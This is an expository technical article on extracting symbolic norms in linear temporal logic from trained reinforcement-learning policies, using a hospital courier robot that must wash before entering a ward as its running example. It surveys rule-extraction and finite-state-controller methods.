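# Translating reinforcement-learning policies into symbolic norms with temporal conditions

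## Policies, norms and temporal logic

Reinforcement learning uses trial and error to train an agent, a program or robot that acts step by step in an environment. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase its total reward in the long run. Training produces a policy, a function that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes this function, and the stored policy is only a long list of numerical weights.

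People express their expectations of an agent as norms, which are rules that oblige, forbid or permit something, often under a condition and in a certain order. For example, a norm may require an agent that has handled waste to wash before it enters the ward. A trained policy may well follow such a norm, but no general method exists for extracting the norm from the policy in symbolic form.

Work in the opposite direction, from norms to policies, has gone much further. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) express norms in a temporal logic and train an agent with penalties for violating them. Their case studies include exceptions, temporal obligations, and contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply only after another norm has been violated. AIhub's *IJCAI2025 distinguished paper combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour*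 (2025) describes a successor method that treats each norm as a separate training objective. The method comes with a proof that, when the norms do not conflict, an agent that behaves optimally minimises violations over time. In both projects, a person supplies the norms before training begins.

### Policies and memory

The usual model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) defines an MDP as a set S of states, the actions available in each state, a function P(s, a, s′) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R. The definition in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) also includes an initial state and a discount factor γ below 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

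"Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. If an agent sees the full state, then some policy π(a | s) that depends only on the present state earns as much reward as any policy that also uses the past. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, call such a policy stationary. A general policy may depend on the agent's entire history of states and actions.

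Many algorithms work through action values. The value Q(s, a) is the sum of discounted rewards that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on:

Q(s, a) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … | s₀ = s, a₀ = a]

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates these values for the best policy. After each move from s to s′ it shifts the old estimate by a fraction α, the learning rate, towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in s′:

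Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [R(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The trained agent then takes the action with the highest value. Suppose that at a ward door, turning back has a value of 7.2 and going in has a value of 3.1. The agent turns back, but we can't tell from these two values whether the reason is a hygiene rule, a low battery or a quicker route elsewhere.

Often the agent does not see the full state. It receives an observation oₜ, say a camera image, and many different states can produce the same one. Under this condition, partial observability, the past becomes useful again. A recurrent policy stores what it needs in a hidden state hₜ, a vector of numbers that the network carries along and recomputes at each step from the last hidden state and the new observation:

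hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, oₜ), aₜ ~ π(· | hₜ)

This vector is the policy's memory. Its entries come without names, and a single past event may leave its mark on many of them.

### Propositions, traces and formulas

A state may reach the agent as pixels, a list of measurements or a bare index, while norms refer to things such as wards and washing. Propositions connect the two. A proposition is a named true-or-false fact about a state, such as "the robot is in the ward", and a labelling function L maps each state to the set of propositions true in it. Alcaraz illustrates this with a three-state MDP in which one state is labelled "dog", one is labelled both "dog" and "cold", and one has no label. A program can compute each state's labels when the agent enters it, so nobody has to write them in advance. This is the only practical method when there are infinitely many states. One run of the policy yields a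 trace, which is the sequence of proposition sets that L assigns to the states visited.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for describing traces. The original version concerns traces that never end. Robots finish their shifts, so the variant for finite traces, LTLf, often fits better. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, build its formulas from propositions p by a short grammar:

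φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | X φ | φ U φ

The other connectives are abbreviations. "Or" and "implies" (→) are defined from ¬ and ∧ in the usual way, F φ stands for *true* U φ, and G φ stands for ¬F¬φ. Writing norms very often requires one more convention, weak until (W).

| Formula | True at instant i of a trace when |
|---|---|
| p | p belongs to the set of propositions at i |
| X φ (next) | i is not the last instant, and φ is true at i + 1 |
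| F φ (eventually) | φ is true at i or at some later instant |
| G φ (always) | φ is true at i and at every later instant |
| φ U ψ (until) | ψ is true at some instant j, with j ≥ i, and φ is true at every instant from i up to but not including j |
| φ W ψ (weak until) | φ U ψ is true, or G φ is true |

A whole trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at its first instant.

Some temporal formulas change meaning on finite traces. On an infinite trace, GF φ means that φ recurs forever, and FG φ means that φ holds permanently from some point on. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that on a finite trace both mean only that φ is true at the last instant. The conditional form G(ψ → F φ), "whenever ψ, then φ at that moment or later", keeps its meaning. LTLf cannot express that a trace has even length, although a two-state automaton can check it. Some policies with small memories therefore have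 no exact description in LTLf.

LTLf counts time in steps, and a deadline of two steps must be written out in full as φ ∨ X(φ ∨ X φ). Signal temporal logic (STL) works on real-valued signals such as speed or distance, and its operators have explicit time bounds, such as "within 30 seconds". STL also defines a robustness value, which measures how strongly a trace satisfies or violates a formula.

### The parts of a norm

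A temporal formula can be true or false of a trace, but it does not make the trace right or wrong. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) includes this normative element by defining a norm as an instruction to do or not do something in a given context, which enough members of a community both follow and demand that one another follow.

For translation, a norm has up to five parts. The modality is obligation, prohibition or permission, written O, F and P in deontic logic, the logic of norms. F means "forbidden" here but "eventually" in temporal logic. Each modality can be defined in terms of the others. Alcaraz lists the equivalences, under which a prohibition of p is an obligation of ¬p, and p is permitted exactly when no obligation of ¬p exists. The trigger is the condition that brings the norm into force. The content is what the norm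 requires or rules out, and the deadline is the event or time by which the agent must comply, or until which it must refrain. The consequence of violation is a sanction or a duty to repair. This part may be empty, since Malle and colleagues argue that a community could uphold a norm without ever needing to punish anyone.

*Value Alignment or Misalignment* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) combines deontic and temporal operators in the template G(C → O φ), where C is the trigger and φ is a temporal formula that can express both the norm's content and its deadline. O (obligation) can be replaced by P (permission) or F (prohibition). Other formalisations omit the deontic operator. For example, Kasenberg and Scheutz give a simulated vacuum cleaner the norm "don't talk to humans while they are speaking" as G(human → (¬talk U ¬talking)), where the deadline is the end of the human's speech.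 They treat every formula on the robot's list as an obligation and give it a weight, such as 5 for this norm and 40,000 for not injuring people. Without the list and the weights, the formula would only describe the robot as keeping quiet.

Propositions can also include normative judgements. Alcaraz distinguishes regulative norms, which oblige, forbid or permit, from constitutive norms, which define what counts as what. For example, leaving a shop with an unpaid item counts as stealing, unless the person is the shop's manager. If a vocabulary already contains the proposition "stole", somebody has decided what counts as stealing before any translation starts.

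### A courier robot at the ward door

Take a robot that carries medicines, linen and refuse around a hospital. After a visit to the waste room it must not enter the ward until it has washed. With three propositions, *waste*, *ward* and *wash*, the norm becomes

G(waste → (¬ward W wash))

The trigger is *waste*, the content is staying out of the ward, and *wash* marks the end of the restriction. The modality, prohibition, is not part of the formula. A run that passes through the waste room, the corridor, the wash station and then the ward satisfies the formula. A run that goes from the waste room through the corridor straight into the ward violates it on entry. The formula uses W so that a robot that leaves the waste room and parks at its charging dock for the night does not violate it. With U, the robot would have to wash before the shift ended, even if it never went near a patient.

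Suppose the robot arrives at the ward door with a delivery, and its camera image is the same whether it came from the pharmacy or the waste room. It should enter if it came from the pharmacy, but turn round and wash if it came from the waste room. A policy that sees only the current image must enter with the same probability e in both cases. It therefore breaks the norm on a fraction e of visits from the waste room and fails to deliver on a fraction 1 − e of visits from the pharmacy, and no value of e eliminates both failures.

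Adding one bit to the state, a flag *dirty*, fixes this. A wash sets the flag to 0, a visit to the waste room without a wash sets it to 1, and nothing else changes it. The original formula is true of a trace exactly when G(dirty → ¬ward) is, and the second formula can be checked one state at a time. The policy then needs no memory, because the flag records the relevant history.

The same repair works for any norm in LTL. Kasenberg and Scheutz turn the formula into an automaton that reads the labels as the agent moves, then pair every state of the environment with every state of the automaton. In this "product MDP", some stationary policy satisfies the formula with the highest probability any policy can achieve. The courier's automaton needs three states: clean, dirty and "norm already violated".

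### The case for explicit norms

A courier that stays out of the ward when dirty does its job even if no one can write down the rule it follows. Arnold and colleagues give the main argument for still wanting a written rule, in response to a proposal to teach machines human values by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations of behaviour.

Their first point is that people who share a space with a robot judge it by its intentions, its reasons, the norms it follows and what it would have done in other circumstances, and expect an account of these. A robot in a queue might have to explain that it is waiting for a ticket, or how queues work. Observers cannot get such explanations from its behaviour alone. For example, calling a nurse and rushing over to hold a patient's hand may fulfil the same norm, but an observer who records only actions would count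 them as contradictory.

They also give an example of what a reward can conceal. An agent with 50 dollars is in a shop where a trinket costs 30 dollars and is worth 60 to the agent. If the agent leaves without paying, it risks a penalty of 100. Buying brings a net 30 and stealing brings 60 minus 100 times the chance of getting caught, so the agent steals whenever that chance is below 30 per cent. A second agent that infers its rewards from the first one's behaviour will also learn to shoplift, and because its training is opaque, it is hard to persuade it to stop.

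The other argument concerns time. Arnold and colleagues construct an environment with three states. From s₀, where p is true, the agent can only go to s₁, where q is true. From s₁ it can go on to s₂, where r and s are true, or back to s₀. From s₂ it can only return to s₁. Two norms apply: after p, the agent must bring about q and then r; after s, it must bring about q and then *not* r. At s₁, the agent must therefore go to s₂ if it came from s₀, and to s₀ if it came from s₂. But for any reward function over these states and actions, some stationary deterministic policy is optimal, and such a policy always makes the same choice at s₁. So no such reward function captures the norms.

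The failure rate of one half that Arnold and colleagues give for stationary policies is the lowest possible. A policy that always goes on to s₂ alternates between s₁ and s₂ and breaks the second norm on every visit to s₁ after the first. A policy that tosses a fair coin at s₁ chooses correctly half the time, and no other probability does better.

Kasenberg and colleagues tried a less abstract case in simulation. A care robot must give care if and only if the patient's last signal was consent. The patient signals only occasionally, and the state records a signal only when it occurs. They generated 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each from a planner that followed the norm, and ran a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm on them. Over 500 trials, the resulting agent did the wrong thing in 30 to 70 per cent of time steps, about as well as chance. This was almost certain from the set-up,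 because between signals the state does not show whether the patient last gave or withdrew consent. Their formula for the norm also uses the strong until, which requires every grant of consent to be followed eventually by a withdrawal, and every withdrawal by a new grant. This does no harm on an endless run, but on a finite trace the last signal is never followed by its opposite, so even a perfect robot violates the formula.

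Both examples could be handled as the courier's was, by adding a flag that puts the missing fact into the state. Kasenberg and colleagues answer that designers can do this only if they know which part of the past will matter, which nearly amounts to knowing the norm already. If the state stored the entire past instead, the agent would never meet the same state twice and so could not generalise. They grant that a recurrent network might learn to store the right information in its hidden state, but doubt that anything so hard to interpret would suit ethical uses. The argument against rewards applies only to rewards over a fixed set of states, so a recurrent policy escapes it. Such a policy can keep the courier's norm by storing something like the *dirty* flag across its hidden state, in a form nobody can read.

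Other researchers have accepted that opacity in return for scale. Peschl (2021), for example, left the norms inside a learned reward in *Training for Implicit Norms in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. In a grid world of a burning warehouse, an agent earned reward for spending time on a goal tile while lost workers wandered about. In ten demonstrations, a human went to the workers and ignored the tile. Peschl used an adversarial method to learn a reward from these demonstrations, training one network to tell the human's moves from the agent's and training the agent to make moves that the network would classify as human. Peschl then combined this reward with the one for the tile. With a weight of 0.1 on the learned reward, after a million training steps, the agent collected the workers and still spent its spare time on the tile.

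Peschl justified this approach by arguing that earlier methods needed small state spaces or hand-made features, and that blocking single bad actions cannot enforce a constraint whose effects unfold over time. Both points are fair, but the policy chooses an action from the present grid alone. It can plan ahead for the workers, but it could not keep the courier's norm unless the grid showed where the robot had been. Peschl also assumed that the demonstrated norms agree with one another and left conflicting norms to later work.

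Implicit norms look weakest when they conflict. Malle and colleagues observe that agents trained on rewards or demonstrations learn how to behave without learning a representation of any norm, so they "cannot express what they have learned" beyond marking an action as the best one. They also cannot recognise that two norms clash. Scheutz and Little, in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, likewise argue that reinforcement-learning agents in general never abstract principles, so they have none to weigh against each other or to cite when a person asks for a justification.

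Arnold and Scheutz warn in *Understanding the spirit of a norm* that a rigid interpretation of a norm often misses its spirit. The courier formula, for example, would keep the robot out of the ward during a fire, which its writer would not have wanted. A policy trained on rich experience might handle the fire better. This is a reason to be careful with extracted rules, but I think it is a weaker reason not to extract them, because a person who can read the rule can notice that it lacks an exception.

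With translation, developers would not have to choose between the two. They could train at any scale with the norms left implicit, then extract the norms to inspect and correct them.

### The translation problem

The inputs to the task are a policy π (with its hidden state, if it has one), the environment or a simulator of it, and a vocabulary of propositions with a labelling function. The output should be a set of norms over that vocabulary that meets three conditions.

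- The policy follows the norms: its traces satisfy the corresponding formulas with high probability.
- The norms are informative about this policy.
- They deserve the name of norms.

Kasenberg and colleagues define norm inference, a problem closely related to translating policies into norms, as the search for a logical formula that explains a set of observed trajectories. In 2018 they called efficient norm inference an open problem, and Scheutz and Little later knew of no method that learns both simple and complex deontic principles from observed actions alone. Translation can use more information, because whoever holds the policy can run it from any starting point and look inside the network.

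Uninformative formulas can easily meet the first condition. Every policy satisfies G(ward → ward). A courier that is never sent to the waste room satisfies the washing norm vacuously, since the trigger never occurs. If the only passage from the waste room to the ward leads through the wash station, every policy satisfies the norm because of the building's layout. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) takes up this problem for agents trained on temporal formulas and examines which clauses of the formula were relevant to the resulting policy. In its running example, on a small grid game called FrozenLake, two paths are equally successful but differ in whether the clause about a reset is vacuous, so success rates alone would not distinguish them.

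Three gaps separate a policy from a set of norms that meets the conditions. The symbol gap is the mismatch between the network's inputs, which are pixels or measurements, and the norm's words. A person or a method has to supply the words *waste*, *ward* and *wash*. If the vocabulary lacks *wash*, no search over formulas will find the courier's norm.

The memory gap arises because the policy stores information about the past in a hidden state, while a temporal formula refers to past events. In the courier example, a translator has to discover that some pattern in the vector hₜ works as a *dirty* flag, and then work out that visiting the waste room switches the flag on and washing switches it off.

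The gap of normative force remains even when the other two are closed. Suppose translation shows that the courier robot never enters the ward between waste and wash. The robot may be following a hygiene rule, or the wash station may simply be next to its charger. Scheutz and Little acknowledge this problem in their own method, which treats an action as obligatory if it is always observed in a given state, although it might merely be the best action available. Kasenberg and colleagues tested for the problem by giving agents in a 4 × 4 grid random rewards and no norms, then applying norm inference to their behaviour. The method still returned formulas, and in many of the 50 trials an agent that obeyed such a formula earned nearly as much reward as the original agent.

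## Rules that depend only on the current state

The simplest rule to extract from a policy links a condition on the current state to an action, such as "at the ward door, if dirty, do not enter". This rule needs no temporal operators, but it uses the propositions *door*, *ward* and *dirty*, which must be inferred from pixels when the input comes from a camera.

### Propositions from pixels and sensor readings

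In a simulator, a programmer can usually write the labelling function by hand. The simulator stores the robot's coordinates, so the function can set *ward* to true whenever they fall inside the ward's walls. A physical robot may not have access to such variables, and its labelling function then has to use images to determine which propositions are true.

*Symbolic Task Inference in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hasanbeig, Jeppu and colleagues, 2024) uses image segmentation to obtain labels. Its system, DeepSynth, speeds up training by inferring an automaton from the agent's traces. One test was the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a character must use ladders and a rope, jump over a skull, fetch a key and open a door. A segmentation program divides the screen into objects, and the labelling function checks which of them overlap. If the character's pixels touch the rope's in any of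 the last four frames, the label is {rope}.

Hasanbeig and colleagues assume that an off-the-shelf program can supply distinct, plausible objects. DeepSynth would work equally well with the labels *obj1* and *obj2*, and names such as "rope" are for human readers. A norm needs those names, so a person still has to provide them. The vocabulary also omits the skull, because touching it ends the game and doesn't help exploration. That choice suits training, but no formula over this vocabulary can express the game's most obvious prohibition, which is against touching the skull.

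A vision-language model, a neural network that answers questions about images, can supply names and labels together. *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) uses one to train agents on tasks described in English. A language model generates propositions from the task descriptions. The vision-language model, Gemma-4-31B, then labels the frames where each proposition is true, using one reference image where it holds and one where it does not. In every test run, the propositions covered everything the tasks required. However, the prompt is limited to conditions that the tasks mention directly. If a courier's instructions mentioned only deliveries, this procedure would not propose *waste* or *wash*, even if the trained policy responded to both.

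Accuracy varied greatly between propositions. In a simulated scene with a robot arm, a drawer, a window and a cube, the model produced these results:

| Proposition | Frames where true (%) | Accuracy (%) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube is in the drawer | 17.0 | 99.3 | 97.8 | 98.4 |
| Drawer is unlocked | 51.8 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 98.0 |
| Window is unlocked | 54.5 | 97.0 | 98.4 | 96.2 |
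| Drawer is open | 31.9 | 74.6 | 56.3 | 90.1 |
| Window is fully open | 36.1 | 59.0 | 42.8 | 40.3 |

Precision is the share of the model's "true" labels that are correct, and recall is the share of actually true frames that the model labels "true". For the open window, a program that always answered "no" would be right in 63.9 per cent of frames, more than the model.

Parac and Ardon also trained a small network on the model's labels. In a simple grid world, this removed almost all the remaining errors and raised precision from 94.5 to 100 per cent. For the open window, accuracy stayed at about 58 per cent. Training on many examples can average out scattered labelling mistakes, but the network reproduces consistent ones.

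### From wrong labels to wrong rules

Suppose a policy never presses a certain button while the drawer is open and always presses it while the drawer is closed. The rule "if the drawer is open, don't press" then describes the policy exactly. But with the labels above, only 56.3 per cent of the frames marked "open" show an open drawer. The policy presses the button in the other 43.7 per cent, so those frames are wrongly counted as violations.

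Rare conditions make this worse. Let d be the share of states in which a proposition is true, t the chance that the labeller detects it, and f the chance of a false alarm. The precision is then

dt / (dt + (1 − d)f)

If a robot is dirty in 1 per cent of states and the labeller is right 99 per cent of the time on both dirty and clean states, half of the "dirty" labels are false. Norms often have rare triggers like this one.

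A wrong label affects a rule about the current state only at the step where it occurs, but a temporal rule can carry the error forward. For example, if a labeller falsely reports *wash*, the courier's *dirty* flag stays at 0 until the next visit to the waste room. Parac and Ardon measured the effect in a grid world where the agent had to visit red objects before blue ones and blue before green, while an automaton tracked its progress. When they flipped each label with a probability of 2 per cent, the automaton ended up in a wrong state in 46 per cent of episodes, and the agent's success rate fell from 0.98 to 0.55. At 5 per cent, the success rate was 0.16.

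Parac and Ardon address this by tracking a probability for each state of the automaton instead of picking a single state. This raised the two success rates to 0.79 and 0.52. The calculation requires the labeller's error rate for every proposition. They estimate these rates from a set of correctly labelled runs, so the method reduces hand-labelling but does not eliminate it.

### From action values to weighted norms

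Once a vocabulary exists, the most direct translation starts from the action values. *Normative Rule Extraction from Implicit Learning into Explicit Representation* (Abdul Kadir, Selamat and Krejcar, 2020) uses an agent that learns by Q-learning in environments from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of test problems. Two components, Dynamic Deontics and a Hierarchical Knowledge Base, convert what the agent has learned into explicit norms. Each norm consists of a state, an action, a weight and a modality, which is either obligation or prohibition. An agent can then deliberate over these norms and act on them.

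The norms helped agents reach the best policy sooner, and obligations and prohibitions together worked better than either alone. The norms were most useful as prior knowledge for an agent that had another way of coordinating its actions, and performed poorly without one. Any such method has to trade coverage against readability. A list with a norm for every state and action restates the Q-table and is no easier to read, while a list of only the strongest norms is readable but gives no guidance in most states.

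If the norms capture what the agent has learned, giving them back to an agent should help it. Abdul Kadir, Selamat and Krejcar (2024) tested this in *Norm Augmented Reinforcement Learning Agents With Synthesized Normative Rules*, using a "norm augmented Q-table" that adjusts the agent's action values according to the norms. They applied norms both during learning and offline. Performance improved only with norms that had been edited offline and had absolute values for salience, the strength of a norm. They conclude that unstable salience limits the method and that norm extraction needs improvement.

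The instability probably arises because the weights are computed from action values, which change throughout learning. Each norm also alters those values, and therefore the next norm computed from them. Fixing the weights offline breaks this feedback loop. But the edited norms are no longer purely what the method extracted, so their success is weak evidence that extraction alone had found the right rules.

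### Mining rules from a deep policy

A Q-table has a row for every state, which is impossible when a state consists of dozens of measurements. For deep policies, Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, developed LEGIBLE, which looks for rules that cover only part of the policy's behaviour. A positive rule states that the policy takes an action under certain conditions, and a negative rule that it avoids one. In the game *Pac-Man*, for example, LEGIBLE found the negative rule

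−north ← wall to the north

To mine such rules, Tappler and colleagues run the policy for 600 episodes, record its states and actions, and sort each numerical measurement into one of ten intervals. A tool called LIME then tests which features of a state mattered by making small changes to the state and tracking how the policy's choice changes. The rule-learning algorithm RIPPER builds each rule condition by condition, favouring the features LIME found important. For a positive rule about going north, the examples are states where the policy went north, and the counterexamples are all other states. For a negative rule, the examples are states where north had the lowest Q-value of all actions, and the counterexamples are states where the policy went north. LEGIBLE keeps a rule only if it is at least 90 per cent accurate and applies in at least 1 per cent of cases.

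A person then supplies domain knowledge as metamorphic relations, which specify how an action should change when the situation changes. For instance, rotating a *Pac-Man* maze by 90 degrees should turn "don't go north into a wall" into "don't go east into a wall". LEGIBLE generates the rotated rules and enforces them while the policy runs, overriding any choice that breaks them. If the reward rises significantly, the policy had a weakness that the rules correct.

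Tappler and colleagues tested policies in six *Pac-Man* levels and five driving environments. In *Pac-Man*, between 8 and 16 per cent of the generalised rule sets exposed a weakness, compared with at most 2 per cent of random changes to the policy's actions. They then combined the helpful rule sets. The average rewards in four of the environments were:

| Environment | Policy alone | Policy with rules | Policy trained twice as long |
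|---|---|---|---|
| *Pac-Man*, small level | 1,023.6 | 1,268.9 | 1,018.4 |
| *Pac-Man*, original level | 1,590.5 | 2,013.6 | 1,552.4 |
| Fast highway | 48.1 | 193.8 | 74.3 |
| Intersection | 11.5 | 12.7 | 11.7 |

These results show that the rules can improve a policy, but they are weaker evidence that the rules describe it accurately. If enforcing a rule raises the reward, the policy was not already following that rule everywhere. In the small *Pac-Man* level, the policy had learned the useful rule "don't go north if there is no food there and a wall is in the way", but had not fully learned the equivalent rules for the other directions. The rules rotated to cover those directions therefore describe a better policy than the one Tappler and colleagues started with. In three of the five driving environments, randomly generated rules also exposed more weaknesses than rules based on domain knowledge,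 so a gain in reward does not show that a rule reflects anything the policy had learned.

LEGIBLE bases its negative rules, which look like prohibitions, on a ranking of actions by value. Every state has a lowest-valued action, even when all the actions are harmless. The *Pac-Man* agent avoids walls because bumping into one wastes a step and loses one point.

### Networks that convert into logic programs

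LEGIBLE leaves much of the policy unexplained. Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025), in *Neural DNF-MT*, get complete programs by training a network whose parts already resemble logical operators. Every input x is 1 for true or −1 for false, with values in between for uncertainty, and every node computes

y = tanh(Σ wᵢxᵢ + β), with β = δ(max |wᵢ| − Σ |wᵢ|)

With δ = 1, the node behaves like "and". Suppose it has n inputs, all with weight 6, so that β = 6 − 6n. If every input is true, the weighted sum is 6n, adding β gives 6, and the output, tanh(6), is almost exactly 1. If one input is false, the sum drops by 12, the total is −6, and the output is almost −1. With δ = −1, the node behaves like "or". A weight of −6 negates an input, and a weight of 0 removes it.

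The network has a layer of "and" nodes followed by a layer with one "or" node for each action. During training, the weights can take any value. Afterwards, an algorithm prunes connections that make little or no difference to the policy, rounds the remaining weights to −6, 0 or 6, prunes again and writes out each node as a rule. If the policy always picks one action, the result is an ordinary logic program. If the policy chooses at random, the algorithm leaves the "or" layer unrounded and attaches a probability to each action.

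In the Door Corridor environment, the agent sees a 3 × 3 grid of its surroundings and must pass through three doors. An additional network creates propositions from the grid, and a solver searches for the shortest definition of each. One proposition meant "closed door one step ahead", and the corresponding rule was to operate the door when that proposition is true. This partly closes the symbol gap, but the grid's cells already distinguish walls from doors, and definitions in terms of raw pixels would be much harder to read.

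In this environment, 26 of 32 training runs produced policies that finished the corridor, and 25 of those policies converted into logic programs that finished it in the minimum number of steps. The other conversion failed because of rounding. One "or" node had input weights of 1.29, 0.76 and 4.33, and the input with the largest weight kept the node false. Rounding changed all three weights to 6, so a previously weaker input could switch the node on, and the program prescribed two actions at once.

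Rounding also reduced performance on other tasks. In Blackjack, the win rate fell from 42.2 per cent for the network to 40.8 per cent for the extracted program. The share of states where the preferred action differed from a reference strategy rose from 20.7 to 27.9 per cent. In Taxi, where the agent picks up a passenger and drives to a hotel, Baugh and colleagues could not train the special network directly, so they trained it to imitate an ordinary one. On average, the resulting networks failed to finish from 3.3 of the 300 starting states after rounding and pruning.

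The logic programs' greatest strength is that people can edit them. Baugh and colleagues changed the corridor so that the agent had to operate the goal instead of walking onto it. An ordinary network failed at this new task without retraining. They then edited a few rules in the logic program and converted it back into a network, which solved the task in the minimum number of steps.

Other researchers extract rules from ordinary trained networks. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) recovers rules in the logic-programming language Prolog from a frozen policy, then edits them and keeps any changes that raise the reward, so the program can differ from the policy where the policy was wrong. *ORCAID* (2026) handles continuous actions, such as a steering angle, by dividing the states into regions and fitting a linear formula for the action in each region.

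In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) observe that decision-tree rules extracted from policies often remain too complex for people to understand. They simplify the rules step by step and rerun the policy to check that its performance has not dropped. This check could miss the removal of an important norm. For example, if the courier seldom arrives dirty, deleting its *dirty* rule may hardly change the average reward.

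### The courier's rule with and without the flag

All these methods can only use distinctions that are present in the state. At the ward door, let the courier choose between entering and turning back to wash. A simple conversion forbids entry if it has the lower value, makes it obligatory if it has the higher value, and uses the gap as the weight. With invented Q-values, this gives:

| State at the door | Q(enter) | Q(turn back) | Gap | Extracted norm |
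|---|---|---|---|---|
| *dirty* = 1 | 3.1 | 7.2 | −4.1 | entering forbidden, weight 4.1 |
| *dirty* = 0 | 9.1 | 7.0 | +2.1 | entering obligatory, weight 2.1 |
| No flag, half of arrivals dirty | 6.1 | 7.1 | −1.0 | entering forbidden, weight 1.0 |

The last row averages the first two. It assumes that a controller that knows the flag takes over after this one decision, so the later rewards stay the same. In general, if a fraction d of arrivals are dirty, the gap is 2.1(1 − d) − 4.1d. When d exceeds about 0.34, the gap is negative and the extracted rule is "never enter".

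With d = ½, this rule is right for the dirty half of arrivals and wrong for the clean half. Entering at random with a fixed probability e gives the same error rate, ½e + ½(1 − e) = ½. If no controller takes over, "never enter" is even worse in practice, because the robot washes, returns to the same view of the door and turns back again, so it never makes the delivery.

Baugh and colleagues encountered the same problem in an environment called Switcheroo Corridor, where the actions "left" and "right" have swapped effects in one position. When the agent could see its position number, the extracted program had two rules, one to go left in position 1 and one to go right everywhere else. When the agent could see only the adjacent walls, position 1 looked the same as position 2, so the program chose left with probability 0.581 and right with probability 0.419.

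That program is an accurate translation because the policy does choose at random. But a recurrent policy that always chooses correctly could produce the same numbers. Suppose a courier with a memory enters whenever it is clean and turns back whenever it is dirty. If it arrives dirty half the time, a rule based on the camera image alone will give entry a probability of 0.5, and the policy will look random even though it follows the norm perfectly. Telling these cases apart requires access to the policy's memory.

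### Obligation or convenience

Even with the flag, the table lists entering as "obligatory" with weight 2.1 when the courier is clean. No hospital rule requires a clean robot to enter; it enters because it has a delivery to make. The prohibition for a dirty robot comes from the same calculation, and its larger weight does not make it a different kind of norm.

In the shop example from Arnold and colleagues, if the chance of getting caught is 10 per cent, stealing the trinket is worth 60 − 10 = 50 and buying it is worth 30. The conversion would therefore produce an obligation to steal, with weight 20.

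The weights have no natural unit either. If a designer multiplies every reward by ten, every gap grows tenfold, but the best policy stays the same. Under a rule such as "call it an obligation if the gap exceeds 3", the agent with the larger rewards would have many more obligations than the agent with the original rewards, even though they behave identically.

One way to defend the use of gaps is to define an agent's obligations as whatever has the highest expected value, as some deontic logics do. This makes the conversion correct by definition, but it also makes stealing the trinket obligatory. Another is to use the looser definition from Abdul Kadir and colleagues, in which a norm may be either behaviour that a society expects or behaviour that is merely common in it. A regularity could count as a norm in the second sense, but one agent's Q-table is not evidence of what is common in a society.

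The other defence applies when the designer has built penalties for violations into the reward, as Neufeld and colleagues do. Part of the gap then reflects a norm. Since action values are sums of expected rewards, a designer who tracks the penalties separately can compute how much of the gap comes from them. For the dirty courier, perhaps 3.8 of the 4.1 comes from the hygiene penalty and 0.3 from a shorter route. But the designer needs a record of which rewards were penalties and what they were for, and that record already contains the norm.

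## Extracting finite-state controllers from recurrent policies

Extraction methods replace a recurrent policy's hidden state hₜ with a small set of memory nodes and a table of transitions between them, to find out what information the policy stores. For the courier, the nodes should encode the missing *dirty* flag.

### Few distinctions in many numbers

Strictly speaking, every recurrent network run on a computer is a finite-state machine, because computers store numbers with limited precision. A hidden state of D numbers with b bits each can take at most 2ᵇᴰ values (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026, *Differentiable Exact Learning*). For 32 numbers of 32 bits, this limit has 309 digits, so listing the values would be useless.

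Far fewer of these values lead to different behaviour. Two hidden states are equivalent if the policy would act the same way from both, whatever it observed next. Suppose the washing norm is the only reason the courier's actions depend on the past. Its histories then fall into two classes, those with a visit to the waste room since the last wash and those without, regardless of how many deliveries it has made.

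Training can also push a network towards a few distinct states. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, studied simple recurrent networks, which pass each number in the hidden state through the function tanh. As the weights grow during training, the outputs of tanh approach −1 or 1, an effect called saturation. In the limit, each number is −1 or 1, so the hidden state can take only finitely many values. When they kept training their networks after reaching perfect accuracy, the number of states they could extract tended to fall for six of seven tasks. They suggest saturation as a possible cause. Training does not guarantee a small machine, and a policy that needs many distinctions will not have one.

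### The courier's controller

*Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) defines a finite-state controller as a tuple (N, n₀, δ, η). N is a finite set of memory nodes, and the controller starts at node n₀. Given node n and an observation z from a finite set Z, the action function δ(a | n, z) gives the probability of action a, and the update function η(n′ | n, z) gives the probability that n′ is the next node.

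The courier needs two nodes. Each cell of this table contains an action and the next node:

| Node | Waste room | Wash station | Ward door | Corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean (start) | load refuse, *dirty* | drive on, *clean* | enter, *clean* | drive on, *clean* |
| dirty | load refuse, *dirty* | wash, *clean* | turn back, *dirty* | drive on, *dirty* |

All the probabilities here are 0 or 1. At the ward door, the same observation leads to different actions depending on the current node. The node changes only in the waste room and at the wash station, so the table also shows which events switch the memory on and off.

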